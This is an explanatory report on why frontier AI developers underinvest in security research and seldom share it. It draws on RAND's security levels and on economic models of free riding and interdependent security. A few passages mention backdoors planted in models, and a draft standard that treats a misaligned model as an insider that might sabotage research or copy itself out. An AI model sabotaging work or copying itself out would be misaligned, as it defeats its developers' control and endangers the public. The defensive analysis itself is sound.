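# Sharing security research and software across the AI industry

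## What frontier AI developers protect and what they could share

Frontier developers are the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of the day. Each has to protect its models and the research behind them from intruders, and they need similar defences. Security research produces methods, standards, designs, programs and warnings, and much of this would be as useful to a competitor as to the company that made it.

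Two rival developers may face the same intruders, who want to copy the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Suppose the first developer has built a program that limits how fast data can leave the computers holding its weights. According to a report on weight theft by the US research organisation RAND (2024), the largest models were terabytes in size. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take 23 days to leave, which gives the developer a fair chance of noticing. The second developer has no such program. It could write its own, or the first could share a copy without weakening its own protection, provided the program does not depend on secrecy to work.

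Anthropic announced limits of this kind on 22 May 2025, alongside its model Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It counted them among more than 100 security controls, many of which follow common good practice, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. Anthropic described the limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to get the weights out before being detected, even if much of the company's systems were already compromised. The announcement explains the principle but gives no code, rates or thresholds, so a rival would still have to do the engineering.

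### What there is to steal or spoil

RAND concentrated on weights because they combine the computing, data and algorithmic improvements that make a model expensive to develop. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later research agenda that draws on more than 20 experts, refers to billions of dollars in research and development. Running a stolen copy costs very little by comparison, and the thief avoids the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

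Other assets are harder to keep secret. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so others have access to it too. Training code is stored on many engineers' machines. A model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on model weights to cover them. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable techniques are compact enough to leak in casual conversation, which a cap on outbound data can't prevent.

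A thief also gains something different from stealing weights than from stealing a training method. Stolen weights are ready to run. Someone who had learned early how to train models on human ratings of their answers would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards, provided they had their own chips, data and engineers.

An attacker may also prefer to attack a model's integrity, changing the weights in place rather than stealing them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* treats malicious modification and sabotage as dangers alongside theft. It gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor, a hidden way to control or disrupt the system, in peacetime for use in a war. The rate limiter would not detect this because the weights stay where they are.

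*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers. It aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability together. It also covers a model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. It treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, since a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside systems.

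### The attackers and the five Security Levels

RAND's Security Levels rank a system by the strongest attack it could be expected to stop. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker with a rough headcount, budget and amount of time.

| Level | Operation the system should stop | Example of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
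| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and more access | A criminal hacking syndicate |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation |
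| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but the definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND sets benchmark measures for each level, and each level includes the measures from those below it. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3, fewer people have access, and they must work through software that makes the weights harder to copy. At SL4, the company enforces the cap on outbound data in hardware and adds confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data and code from the rest of the machine while they are in use. At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for production use. RAND judged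 SL5 out of reach in 2024, but the task force behind the draft standard wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

These benchmarks are pooled expert judgement, and they are better supported at the lower security levels. The 32 people RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about rate limits, which some called extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thought both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. If the second group is right, sharing a rate limiter with a competitor would be much less useful.

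A company can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic secrets at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

RAND listed 38 methods of attack on weights and sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw
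- compromising credentials, for instance by tricking an employee out of a password
- undermining the access-control system itself, as with a deliberate weakness in an encryption product
- bypassing that system, perhaps by finding a second and less secure copy of the weights
- AI-specific attacks, such as a prompt that makes the system execute code
- unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps and stray electromagnetic signals
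- physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in
- supply chain attacks, through a vendor or through outside code
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired

Any one of these attacks can be enough, so a strong defense against one does not make up for a weak defense against another. For example, a rate limiter slows a thief who sends the weights out over the network but does not stop one who carries them out on a storage device.

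Not all attack methods need a state's resources. RAND points to a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. In the study of algorithmic secrets, experts rated exposed passwords, faulty configuration and social engineering as feasible even for amateurs, and they worried most about spying through human sources. A developer therefore needs quite different kinds of defences, which is one reason to ask which ones it could get from others.

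### Kinds of security output and what an adopter needs

A standard states what a secure system has to achieve. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, so a company that already follows the catalogue can easily see the differences. Complying is harder than reading the standard. A company needs buildings that meet parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold secret material. It also needs staff who have passed graded vetting, and AI chips with security features that vendors take years to develop.

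An architecture shows how the parts fit together. In the same draft, the computers with direct access to the weights sit in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Transfers that exceed an enclave's outbound limit must go on encrypted physical media. An adopter must be able to rearrange its work around this plan, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that it may prevent training one model across several sites.

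Software needs a compatible system and engineers to install and maintain it. To use the rate limiter, a company must also identify every legitimate reason for data to leave its systems, which Anthropic reported it had to do when building its own limits. Outside software also becomes part of the recipient's supply chain, one of the nine routes of attack. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, companies should keep external code near the weights to a minimum and use only well-established, highly trusted code. The recipient therefore needs people who can read and test the code its rival sends.

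Hardware designs are the hardest to adopt because an AI developer needs a chip maker willing to build them. Gekker and colleagues propose a tamper-resistant module to hold weights. They also want wider use of confidential computing, which can supply attestation, or signed evidence from the hardware about which code is running on it and in what state. Current chips fall short of what SL5 would require. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial suppliers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. A 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, removes the dependence on the main processor.

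Test methods are instructions for finding out whether a defence works. One example is a specification for red-teaming, in which friendly attackers try to break in, but the specification is of little use without people to carry out the attacks. RAND's SL3 benchmark specifies an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot reproduce some of the techniques that states use.

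The discovery of a particular software flaw helps only companies that run the affected software and can install a fix promptly. Many companies install fixes late. The breach of the password manager LastPass started from a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out.

Recipients need the least equipment to use threat warnings, but they have to act on them the fastest. If a warning lists internet addresses that an intruder uses, the recipient needs network logs and someone on duty to search them before the intruder stops using those addresses.

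### Public goods and club goods

Economists sort goods by whether they are rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves less for others, and whether they are excludable, meaning the supplier can keep people from using them. *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual definition of a public good as one that is both non-rivalrous and non-excludable. National defence is the standard example, because Sally's protection takes nothing from Bob's and she could not stop him from enjoying it. A club good is non-rivalrous but excludable, so members can share it without using it up, and outsiders can be kept out. Food and clothes are private goods, which are both rivalrous and excludable.

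Almost every security output is a form of knowledge, which, as CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* puts it, "isn't used up if one person makes use of it". Outputs differ in whether others are excluded from using them, and for most kinds the holder decides that.

| Kind of output | Closest to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Public good, once published | Any company can read it, and an extra reader costs nothing |
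| Architecture | Public good in outline, club good in detail | The general plan can circulate freely; a company has reason to keep its own layout among trusted partners |
| Software | Public good on a public site, club good if only partners receive it | Copies are free; the owner decides who may have the first one |
| Hardware design | Club good in most cases | The owner can license the design to chosen firms; the finished chips are private goods |
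| Test method | Public good, once published | Anyone can follow the instructions; the skilled testers' time is a private good |
| Vulnerability finding | Club good until the details come out | The finder can tell the affected parties first |
| Threat warning | Club good | The sender picks the recipients |

Source code on a public site is not quite a public good, because the owner can attach licence terms or take the page down, and maintainers who spend time helping one user have less time for others. In practice, though, the owner can no longer exclude people once enough of them hold copies. A club good can become a public good within hours, but the reverse rarely happens.

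The clearest club good in the industry belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies support. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony by the Forum's executive director to a US House subcommittee, lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as vulnerabilities (such as ways past a model's safeguards), threats (such as the signs of a particular attacker) and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A warning is just as useful to each member when the other five also have it, but a seventh developer has no claim to see it, even though sending one more copy would cost almost nothing. The Forum also supplies a public good by publishing guidance on its website.

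Companies also seem to be forming private groups to share vulnerability findings. Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes a common arrangement in which companies that sell responses to flaws discovered by AI pool the findings privately and give fixes to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public hears of them. The companies justify this by saying that an attacker can turn a published patch into a working attack within hours. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, noted that Anthropic's public dashboard of vulnerabilities had revealed the details of only 27 of its 1,611 entries after two months. That figure alone doesn't show whether Anthropic was being secretive or waiting for slow repairs.

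The textbook definitions also assume that every user is welcome. In security, an attacker may be among the readers, and a warning the attacker has read may be of very little use to anyone else. Whoever holds a finding or a warning therefore has a reason to exclude people that is unrelated to charging for it.

### Open security tools and open weights

People use "open" both for security tools that anyone may copy and for models whose weights anyone may download, but these are separate decisions. A company could publish its rate limiter without bringing anyone closer to having its model, or publish its weights and keep all its security software private.

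Sharing a security output also carries different risks from releasing model weights. Attackers may learn how a shared defence works and find a way round it, but the company can then change the defence. Once weights are released, people may misuse the model, and no one can recall the copies. RAND concludes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks policymakers to treat open models, the software that runs around them and security tools alike as "defensive assets, not liabilities". NVIDIA sells the chips that such models run on, so it has a stake in how policymakers treat them, though defenders may well benefit from open models they can inspect and adapt. The case for sharing security tools does not depend on the case for releasing models, since someone could think it reckless to release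 a frontier model's weights and still want every developer to have software that prevents such weights from being stolen.

A developer that releases its weights still needs much of the same protection. It has to keep the weights secret until release, and it has to make sure that nobody tampers with the model at any stage of training, because a backdoor would reach everyone who downloads the model.

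## Why companies underinvest in security work and keep it private

A developer decides whether to build a security tool, such as a rate limiter, by comparing the cost of the work with the tool's value to the company. By the time it decides whether to release the tool, it has already spent that money, so it considers only the cost of release, such as staff time to tidy the code, and what it expects to gain or lose once others have a copy. A grant for security research might therefore get more tools built without getting any of them released.

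### Five companies and one tool

Suppose a security tool costs $40 million to build and is worth $15 million to each of five developers. Its total value is $75 million, so building it would leave the group $35 million better off. But a company that built it alone and let the others copy it would lose $25 million.

| Companies that split the cost | Cost to each | Net gain to each that pays | Gain to each that does not |
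|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −25 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | −5 | 15 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | none left |

At least three companies must share the cost for those paying to come out ahead. If exactly three pay, they gain about 1.7 each, while the other two gain 15 each. If four or five have agreed to pay, any one of them does better by dropping out, because the rest will still find the project worthwhile. In a group of three, nobody gains by leaving, because the remaining two would lose 5 each and abandon the work. An agreement among three companies could therefore hold, but each would rather be one of the two that benefit without paying, which is called free riding. While the companies wait for one another to pay, the tool may never get built.

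The problem shrinks if the builder can refuse copies to companies that don't pay. An outside security firm could build the tool, charge each developer 10 and make a profit of 10. That works only if the developers' systems are similar enough to use the same product. There are also so few frontier developers that losing two customers would turn the profit into a loss.

The tool may also protect people outside the five companies, who would suffer if a thief used a stolen model for cyberattacks. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people who have no part in the decision. If the tool prevents 60 of expected harm to the public, its total value is 135, but it is still worth only 15 to each company. This may not matter for a tool that costs 40, since the companies already have reason to build it together. A more thorough version that costs 100 would also be worth building,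 but even if all five companies split the cost, each would pay 20 for something worth 15 to it. Better cooperation among the companies can overcome free riding, but it can't get the more thorough version built. Someone has to pay or act on the public's behalf, through a subsidy or a legal requirement.

AI security seems to lack cheap shared tools. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted rated a curated public collection of security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective project on their list. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* says the field lacks common tools of this kind, though Irregular sells security services and employs several of the agenda's authors. Free riding can't be the whole explanation, because Gekker and colleagues think a small team could start the collection. If the tool in the example cost 10 instead of 40, any of the five companies would gain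 5 by building it alone, though each would gain more if another company built it first.

### How the efforts of several companies combine

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* calculates how much effort each party puts in when a system's reliability depends on all of them. A company gets a value *v* if the system works, and pays *c* for each unit of effort *x*. Its expected payoff is *P*(*F*)*v* − *cx*, where *P* is the chance that the system works and *F* is the combined effort. In the total-effort case, *F* is the sum of the companies' efforts. In the weakest-link case it is the smallest effort, and in the best-shot case the largest.

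Suppose effort costs two companies, A and B, 1 per unit. A working system is worth 10 to A and 20 to B, and the chance of failure falls exponentially as their combined effort rises. Each company then wants to add effort until the chance of failure drops to *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of a unit of effort and *v* is the value of a working system to that company. This is 10% for A and 5% for B.

In the total-effort case, B reduces the risk to 5%, and A does nothing because it would have stopped at 10%. If they counted the benefit to both companies, they would reduce the risk to 3.3%. In the weakest-link case, A stops at 10%, and B has no reason to go further because its effort would change nothing. The best joint choice is 6.7%, which is higher than the 3.3% in the total-effort case because every improvement requires effort from both companies.

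Varian expects B to do all the work in the best-shot case too. With these numbers, though, A can end up doing it instead. If A has already built a tool that cuts the risk to 10%, B gains more by copying it than by paying for a better one, so both companies use the weaker tool.

A company may also try to avoid the work by moving first. Varian found that a total-effort system is never more reliable when one company commits before the other than when both choose at the same time, and is sometimes less reliable. If B makes it clear that it will do nothing, A has to do the work and stops once the risk falls to 10%. Adding companies can also widen the gap between the risk they accept when choosing separately and the risk that would be best for the group. With five companies that each value the system at 10, the risk stays at 10%, while the best joint choice would lower it to 2%.

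| AI security problem | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a tool that everyone can copy, such as a hardware module to hold weights | Best shot: one good design serves all | One company builds it and the rest wait, or nobody pays for the best version |
| Finding flaws in open-source code that all developers run | Total effort: each flaw found and fixed helps everyone | The company with most to gain for its money does the searching and stops too early |
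| Protecting a training technique that several companies know | Weakest link: a thief needs one careless holder | Careful companies get little from extra care |
| Keeping dangerous models away from hostile groups | Weakest link, from the public's point of view | The public is about as safe as the least secure developer |

The last case differs from Varian's model in that each developer has its own weights to protect, so it has reason to do more than its least careful rival. The public gets little from that extra care if a thief can steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

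Weak security at some defence contractors has already exposed others. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) recounts how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter, a project with more than $50 billion in intellectual property. The hackers broke into some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft, then used that access to reach others.

### When protection depends on a partner

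Varian's companies choose how much effort to make, while those in *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) either invest in protection or don't. The paper's first example is airlines. An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another airline that failed to screen it.

In AI, the same situation arises when a developer and a cloud company both hold copies of the same weights. Suppose a theft would cost each company 1,000, an unprotected site has a 20% chance of losing the weights, and each company can remove the risk at its own site for 180. If the partner has protected its site, paying 180 to avoid an expected loss of 200 is worthwhile. If the partner hasn't, the thief may still get the weights there, so protection only lowers the company's overall risk from 36% to 20%. That reduction is worth 160, which is less than the 180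 it costs.

Once both companies have made the same choice, neither gains by switching alone. Each pays 180 if both protect their sites, but faces an expected loss of 360 if neither does. Kunreuther and Heal found the same all-or-nothing pattern for identical companies across a wide range of costs and risks. They also found that the incentive to invest can shrink towards zero as the number of unprotected companies grows. With five unprotected partners in this example, the same protection would be worth only about 66.

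*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to companies that differ from one another and gives conditions for tipping, where a change by a few companies leads the rest to follow. In the example, one company is enough, because once the cloud company protects its site, the developer's best choice is to do the same.

Brookings' *Interdependent Security* concludes that this kind of security cannot generally be left purely to the private market. That seems too pessimistic for a developer and its cloud company, because the developer can require protection in their contract. Rival developers have no such contract, but they usually hold different weights, so a theft from one doesn't expose the other's model. The theory applies to rivals mainly where they use the same supplier or know the same secret.

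### How far self-interest takes a company

Nevo argues that markets will not supply enough security because of an externality and competition. A backdoor saved for a war doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. A company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will also fall behind them, which Nevo calls a race to the bottom.

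As evidence, Nevo cites what companies had promised in public. In version 2.0 of its safety framework, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. In its own framework, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These promises show what the companies were willing to be held to in 2025, though they may have been doing more in practice.

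Nevo also grants that companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed that those incentives would get companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, while SL5 would take at least five years and help from national security agencies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Nevo is a senior author of the Gekker agenda and Ladish credits conversations with RAND's authors for much of his thinking.

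There is still good reason to expect companies to underinvest in the highest levels of security. A developer will pay to stop thieves from taking its customers by selling access to a stolen model, but it may lose no sales if a state uses the same model to break into foreign networks. SL5 is also extremely expensive. Ladish guessed it might take a third of an AI company's budget, though he called the estimate poorly calibrated.

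Varian's model of an attacker suggests why the size of the developer's stake matters so much. If the defender's costs are lower relative to its stake than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter it. If they are higher, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to spend as much as it can. A developer that counts only its own losses may be unable to deter a state, while a defender that also counted the public's losses might be able to.

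Customers can make up only part of the difference. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled an AI provider that sells to several competing firms, which bear the cost of the AI's mistakes. The firms will pay higher fees for a safer AI, but they bargain with the provider over the added value. The provider gets only some of it, so it may invest too little in safety. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors such as bad advice and leaves out catastrophic risks. Weight theft is a harder case because many of the people it could harm aren't customers and pay the provider no fees.

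Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks gives some support to the argument about competition. Under earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's new position that some of the old commitments make sense only if other developers match them. Otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should be required to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a company should try hard to do at least what it thinks the law should require of everyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the industry-wide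 recommendations and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. However, a company that simply found the measures too expensive could also say it was worried about falling behind.

Competition can also encourage companies to improve security. Gekker and colleagues point out that a developer without properly vetted staff can't bid for classified government contracts or see classified intelligence about threats to its systems.

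So Nevo's argument is convincing for SL5 and for sabotage that doesn't reduce a company's profits. It is much less convincing for the measures up to SL3, which protect a company from the thieves most likely to cost it money.

### Why sharing findings is unstable

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that belong to a body for exchanging security information. Each company decides how much to spend on its own security, and the more information it shares, the more its spending also protects the other.

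In one of their examples, the companies would spend 10 and 8 if they shared nothing. If the body can make the first share a quarter of what it learns and the second share half, they cut their spending to about 7 and 6 and are exactly as secure as before. The combined cost would be lowest if the second company spent about 8.5, because half of its work also protects the first. But the second company has no reason to spend that much, since it would pay for all the extra work and get only part of the benefit.

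Sharing can even make a company less secure. In another example, a company that receives its partner's findings cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company still benefits overall because it saves more than it loses from the added risk.

All this assumes that someone enforces the sharing. When each company chooses how much to share before deciding what to spend, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. If one company shares more, its partner can spend less on its own research and then has less to share in return. The model produces this result even without rivalry, since neither company profits from the other's breach. Gordon and colleagues note that such a profit would be another reason not to share.

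This model best fits the exchange of attack warnings and vulnerability findings, where each company hopes to get something back. It fits the release of a finished program less well. It also treats sharing as a one-off choice, whereas companies that deal with one another for years can stop sending warnings to a member that never sends any. Even so, in a 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an industry sharing centre. The survey is old and covers companies in general, but Gekker and colleagues find that failures discovered by one AI organisation often remain unknown to the others until they happen again.

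Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, sharing makes customers more confident, which raises demand for both companies' products and eases price competition. When one company shares more, the other responds by sharing more. The benefit is greatest when the products are close substitutes, so the model would predict a good deal of sharing among frontier developers.

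The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about customers. Gal-Or and Ghose were thinking of companies such as Symantec, whose customers were buying security. A business choosing between two AI models may care how well each developer protects customer data, but it can't easily tell how well each protects its model weights and has little reason to ask. The paper by Gordon and colleagues therefore probably describes weight protection better.

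### Reasons to keep a finished output private

Suppose one of the five companies in the first example has built the tool after all. Releasing it would cost another 3 in staff time and would be worth 60 to the other four. The owner receives none of that 60, so a fairly small cost or worry can prevent the release.

A company may keep a security tool private because sharing it could help competitors. A rival that gets the tool for free can spend the savings on its models, and the owner loses an advantage if customers choose between developers partly on security. Rivals may even gain from a company's weak defences, since they pick up some of the sales it loses after a breach. This concern makes most sense for protections that customers ask about, such as controls on who can read their data, and much less for a rate limiter around the model weights.

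Publishing security code for a training system can reveal how the system works, because the code has to fit that system. Standards and threat warnings reveal much less. A rate limiter's settings, for example, may show how large the weights are and how often the company moves them. Code that decrypts weights as they load may show how the company splits a model across its chips. The company can remove these details and publish only the general mechanism, but someone who knows the training system well has to check the result, and that person's time is expensive.

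Companies keep breaches and flaws private partly to avoid embarrassment. Gal-Or and Ghose cite a 2002 industry report in which IT executives worried more about the effect of breaches on customer confidence than about the direct losses. Reporting in confidence helps only if the recipient keeps the report secret. In January 2003 the security firm NGSS accused CERT, a US government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing its vulnerability reports to third parties that included potential competitors, and NGSS eventually cut ties with CERT. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

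**Liability.** A written account of a weakness could help a customer or investor show in court that the company knew about it. Under a negligence rule, which Varian discusses as a remedy for weakest-link problems, a court sets a level of due care, and a company that falls short pays for the damage. A company that publishes a strict method but follows only part of it may have helped the court set a level that the company itself doesn't meet. If a company shares a tool that fails, the recipient might blame the company. Rivals that exchange information also have to consider competition law.

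**Staff time and support.** Before a tool is released, someone has to remove internal references from the code, write instructions, choose a licence and get approval. After release, users report bugs and expect fixes. If the company stops maintaining the tool, others may go on running a version with known flaws. A security team with more urgent work will leave the release for later even if it has no wish for secrecy, and this may keep more material private than any of the other reasons.

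Unlike the other motives, the fear of helping attackers can be a good reason to withhold work even if a company considers only the public interest.

### Reasons to release it

When a company shares a security tool, other companies will run it on different systems and may find faults that the owner's tests missed. The owner can then fix its own copy. This benefit depends on people using the tool and reporting what they find, so it is much larger for a popular general-purpose program than for one built for a rare type of hardware.

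If a company shares a security design and others adopt it, later standards are more likely to fit the company's existing systems. A company that doesn't share its designs may have to rebuild its systems to fit someone else's. Other developers therefore have reason to check whether a proposed standard improves security or merely suits the company that proposed it.

Publishing security work can help a company recruit, because security engineers can judge a possible employer by what it publishes, and many want credit for their own work. Demand for these engineers has grown quickly. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, with plans to double again soon. But competitors can also use the publications to find people to hire, so they may get some of the benefit.

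Publishing security requirements can lower what a company pays its suppliers. A chip maker that develops a new security feature for a single buyer will want that buyer to cover the full cost. If the buyer publishes its requirements and four other developers ask for the same feature, each of the five might pay a fifth. The company therefore wants its rivals to copy it, which makes this one of the strongest commercial reasons to share a hardware design or specification.

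A company that shares a security tool can protect itself from the effects of a rival's breach. A thief could use a rival's stolen model to attack the company's own network or to offer a cheap competing service. A disaster involving one developer's model could also lead to strict rules for all developers. If protecting each of the four other companies is worth even 1 to the tool's owner, the owner gains 4 by releasing it, at a cost of 3.

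A company has to weigh that gain against the customers it may pick up after a rival's breach, and the balance depends on what the thief takes. A leak of customer records may well send business to competitors, but the theft of a model that can carry out cyberattacks endangers those competitors too. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for the tools that protect the most dangerous models. Most of the benefit would come from getting those tools to the least secure developer, which may not have the engineers to install them.

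## Choosing which security methods to develop jointly

Joint development takes meetings, legal advice and compromise, so rival developers should keep it for the methods where it saves them the most. A method is a strong candidate if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Do several developers need it?
- Would each of them have to spend heavily to build its own?
- Does it take so long to build that someone must start before the need is urgent?
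- Will it work on different companies' chips, clouds and networks?
- Can the companies build it together without revealing much about how they train their models?

Often only part of a method passes. Developers could build a rate limiter together, for example, and each choose its own settings in private.

Suppose five developers each need a tool that stops unapproved code from running near their weights. Each could build its own in 12 engineer-years, or 60 in total. A joint team would need 20, because its version must work on more kinds of system, and each company would then need 3 to adapt it. The total would be 35, a saving of 25. If the companies split the joint work equally, each would spend 7 engineer-years instead of 12.

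The saving depends on how many companies take part and how similar their systems are. Two developers would spend 26 engineer-years working together and a total of 24 working separately, so they should work alone. Three would save 7 engineer-years by working together. If each of the five developers needed 8 engineer-years to adapt the tool instead of 3, they would save nothing, so companies should compare their systems before hiring a joint team.

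This calculation doesn't include delay. Rivals have to agree on requirements before they start, so a company that needs the tool in six months may do better building it alone, even if it spends more.

It also leaves out the danger of a shared flaw, which would let one attack work against all five companies. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues addresses a similar danger on the links between a developer's sites by requiring two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a fault in one product does not expose the traffic. Developers could do something similar by agreeing on one specification and paying two teams to build to it. In the example, that would take 55 engineer-years, slightly less than five separate efforts.

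### What the experts ranked

The closest thing to a ranked list of candidates is the research agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026. They asked what the whole field of AI security needs, a broader question than what competitors should build together.

The researchers invited 30 experts to initial interviews, and five accepted. The researchers used those interviews to list 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas, the researchers removed duplicates, and each participant then scored the projects for importance from 1 to 5. Seven further experts, out of about 20 invited, scored how much effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each project.

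To match the wording of the scoring guide, the researchers converted the importance scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1)).

| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage (46.89) | Hub of security resources (2.29) |
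| 2 | Government intelligence on threats to developers (46.75) | Security assessments and audits (1.74) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents (46.00) | Specifications for elite red-teaming (1.27) |
| 4 | Confidential computing (42.73) | AI incident response (1.00) |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code (41.00) | Risk management for AI agents (0.84) |
| 6 | Public-private investment in security (38.50) | Modelling an AI that attacks its own host (0.65) |
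| 7 | Organisations for sharing incident information (37.89) | Protocols for reporting incidents (0.59) |
| 8 | Security assessments and audits (36.83) | Technical security standards (0.54) |
| 9 | Tamper-proof module for weights (35.54) | Tracing cyber capabilities to effects on society (0.53) |
| 10 | Formal verification of security properties (35.20) | Common terminology (0.51) |

These rankings use raw scores. The agenda's own cost-effectiveness list leaves out assessments and audits, which also appear under importance. It adds background checks for sensitive staff, which scored 0.48. The agenda also merges the three entries on sharing threat and incident information into one.

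The resource hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 2.29, despite an importance score of only 8.75. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which penalizes methods for the effort they require and the work that already exists. The denominator is about 3.8 for the hub and around 2,000 for confidential computing. The experts rated confidential computing nearly five times as important as the hub, but its penalty was hundreds of times larger.

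Part of that penalty may be unjustified. The formula divides credit equally between a new project and every existing one. That makes sense when ten teams are writing the same guide, but less so for confidential computing, where chip makers and cloud companies have already built much of the hardware and lack a common way to check it. A project that supplied one could be worth more because so many others are working in the area.

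The cost-effectiveness ranking is a good guide for a small team choosing a useful project to start. Five frontier developers that pool their money should give more weight to importance, because pooling is meant to pay for work that none would do alone. For a hub, having one organization in charge matters more than having a consortium.

The hub's first place also depends on one expert's rating. Its published average and spread fit only one set of scores, in which 12 experts rated it and one of them gave it a 5. After conversion, that 5 accounts for 100 of the hub's 105 total points. If that expert had given it a 4, the hub would have scored about 0.33 for cost-effectiveness and missed the top ten.

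The importance ranking is also fragile. With 12 raters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 adds 7.5 points to a project's average, and fewer than 12 points separate first place from tenth. The order within the top ten therefore means little, though being in the top ten is more informative. The experts agreed unusually closely about confidential computing, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 0.52 on the original scale, compared with a range of 0.50 to 1.34 across all 68 projects.

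Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were small and recruited through professional networks, and that confidential projects are difficult to count. They also disclose commercial interests. Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, and two of them co-founded the company and hold equity in it. Irregular sells red-teaming, assessments and audits, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents.

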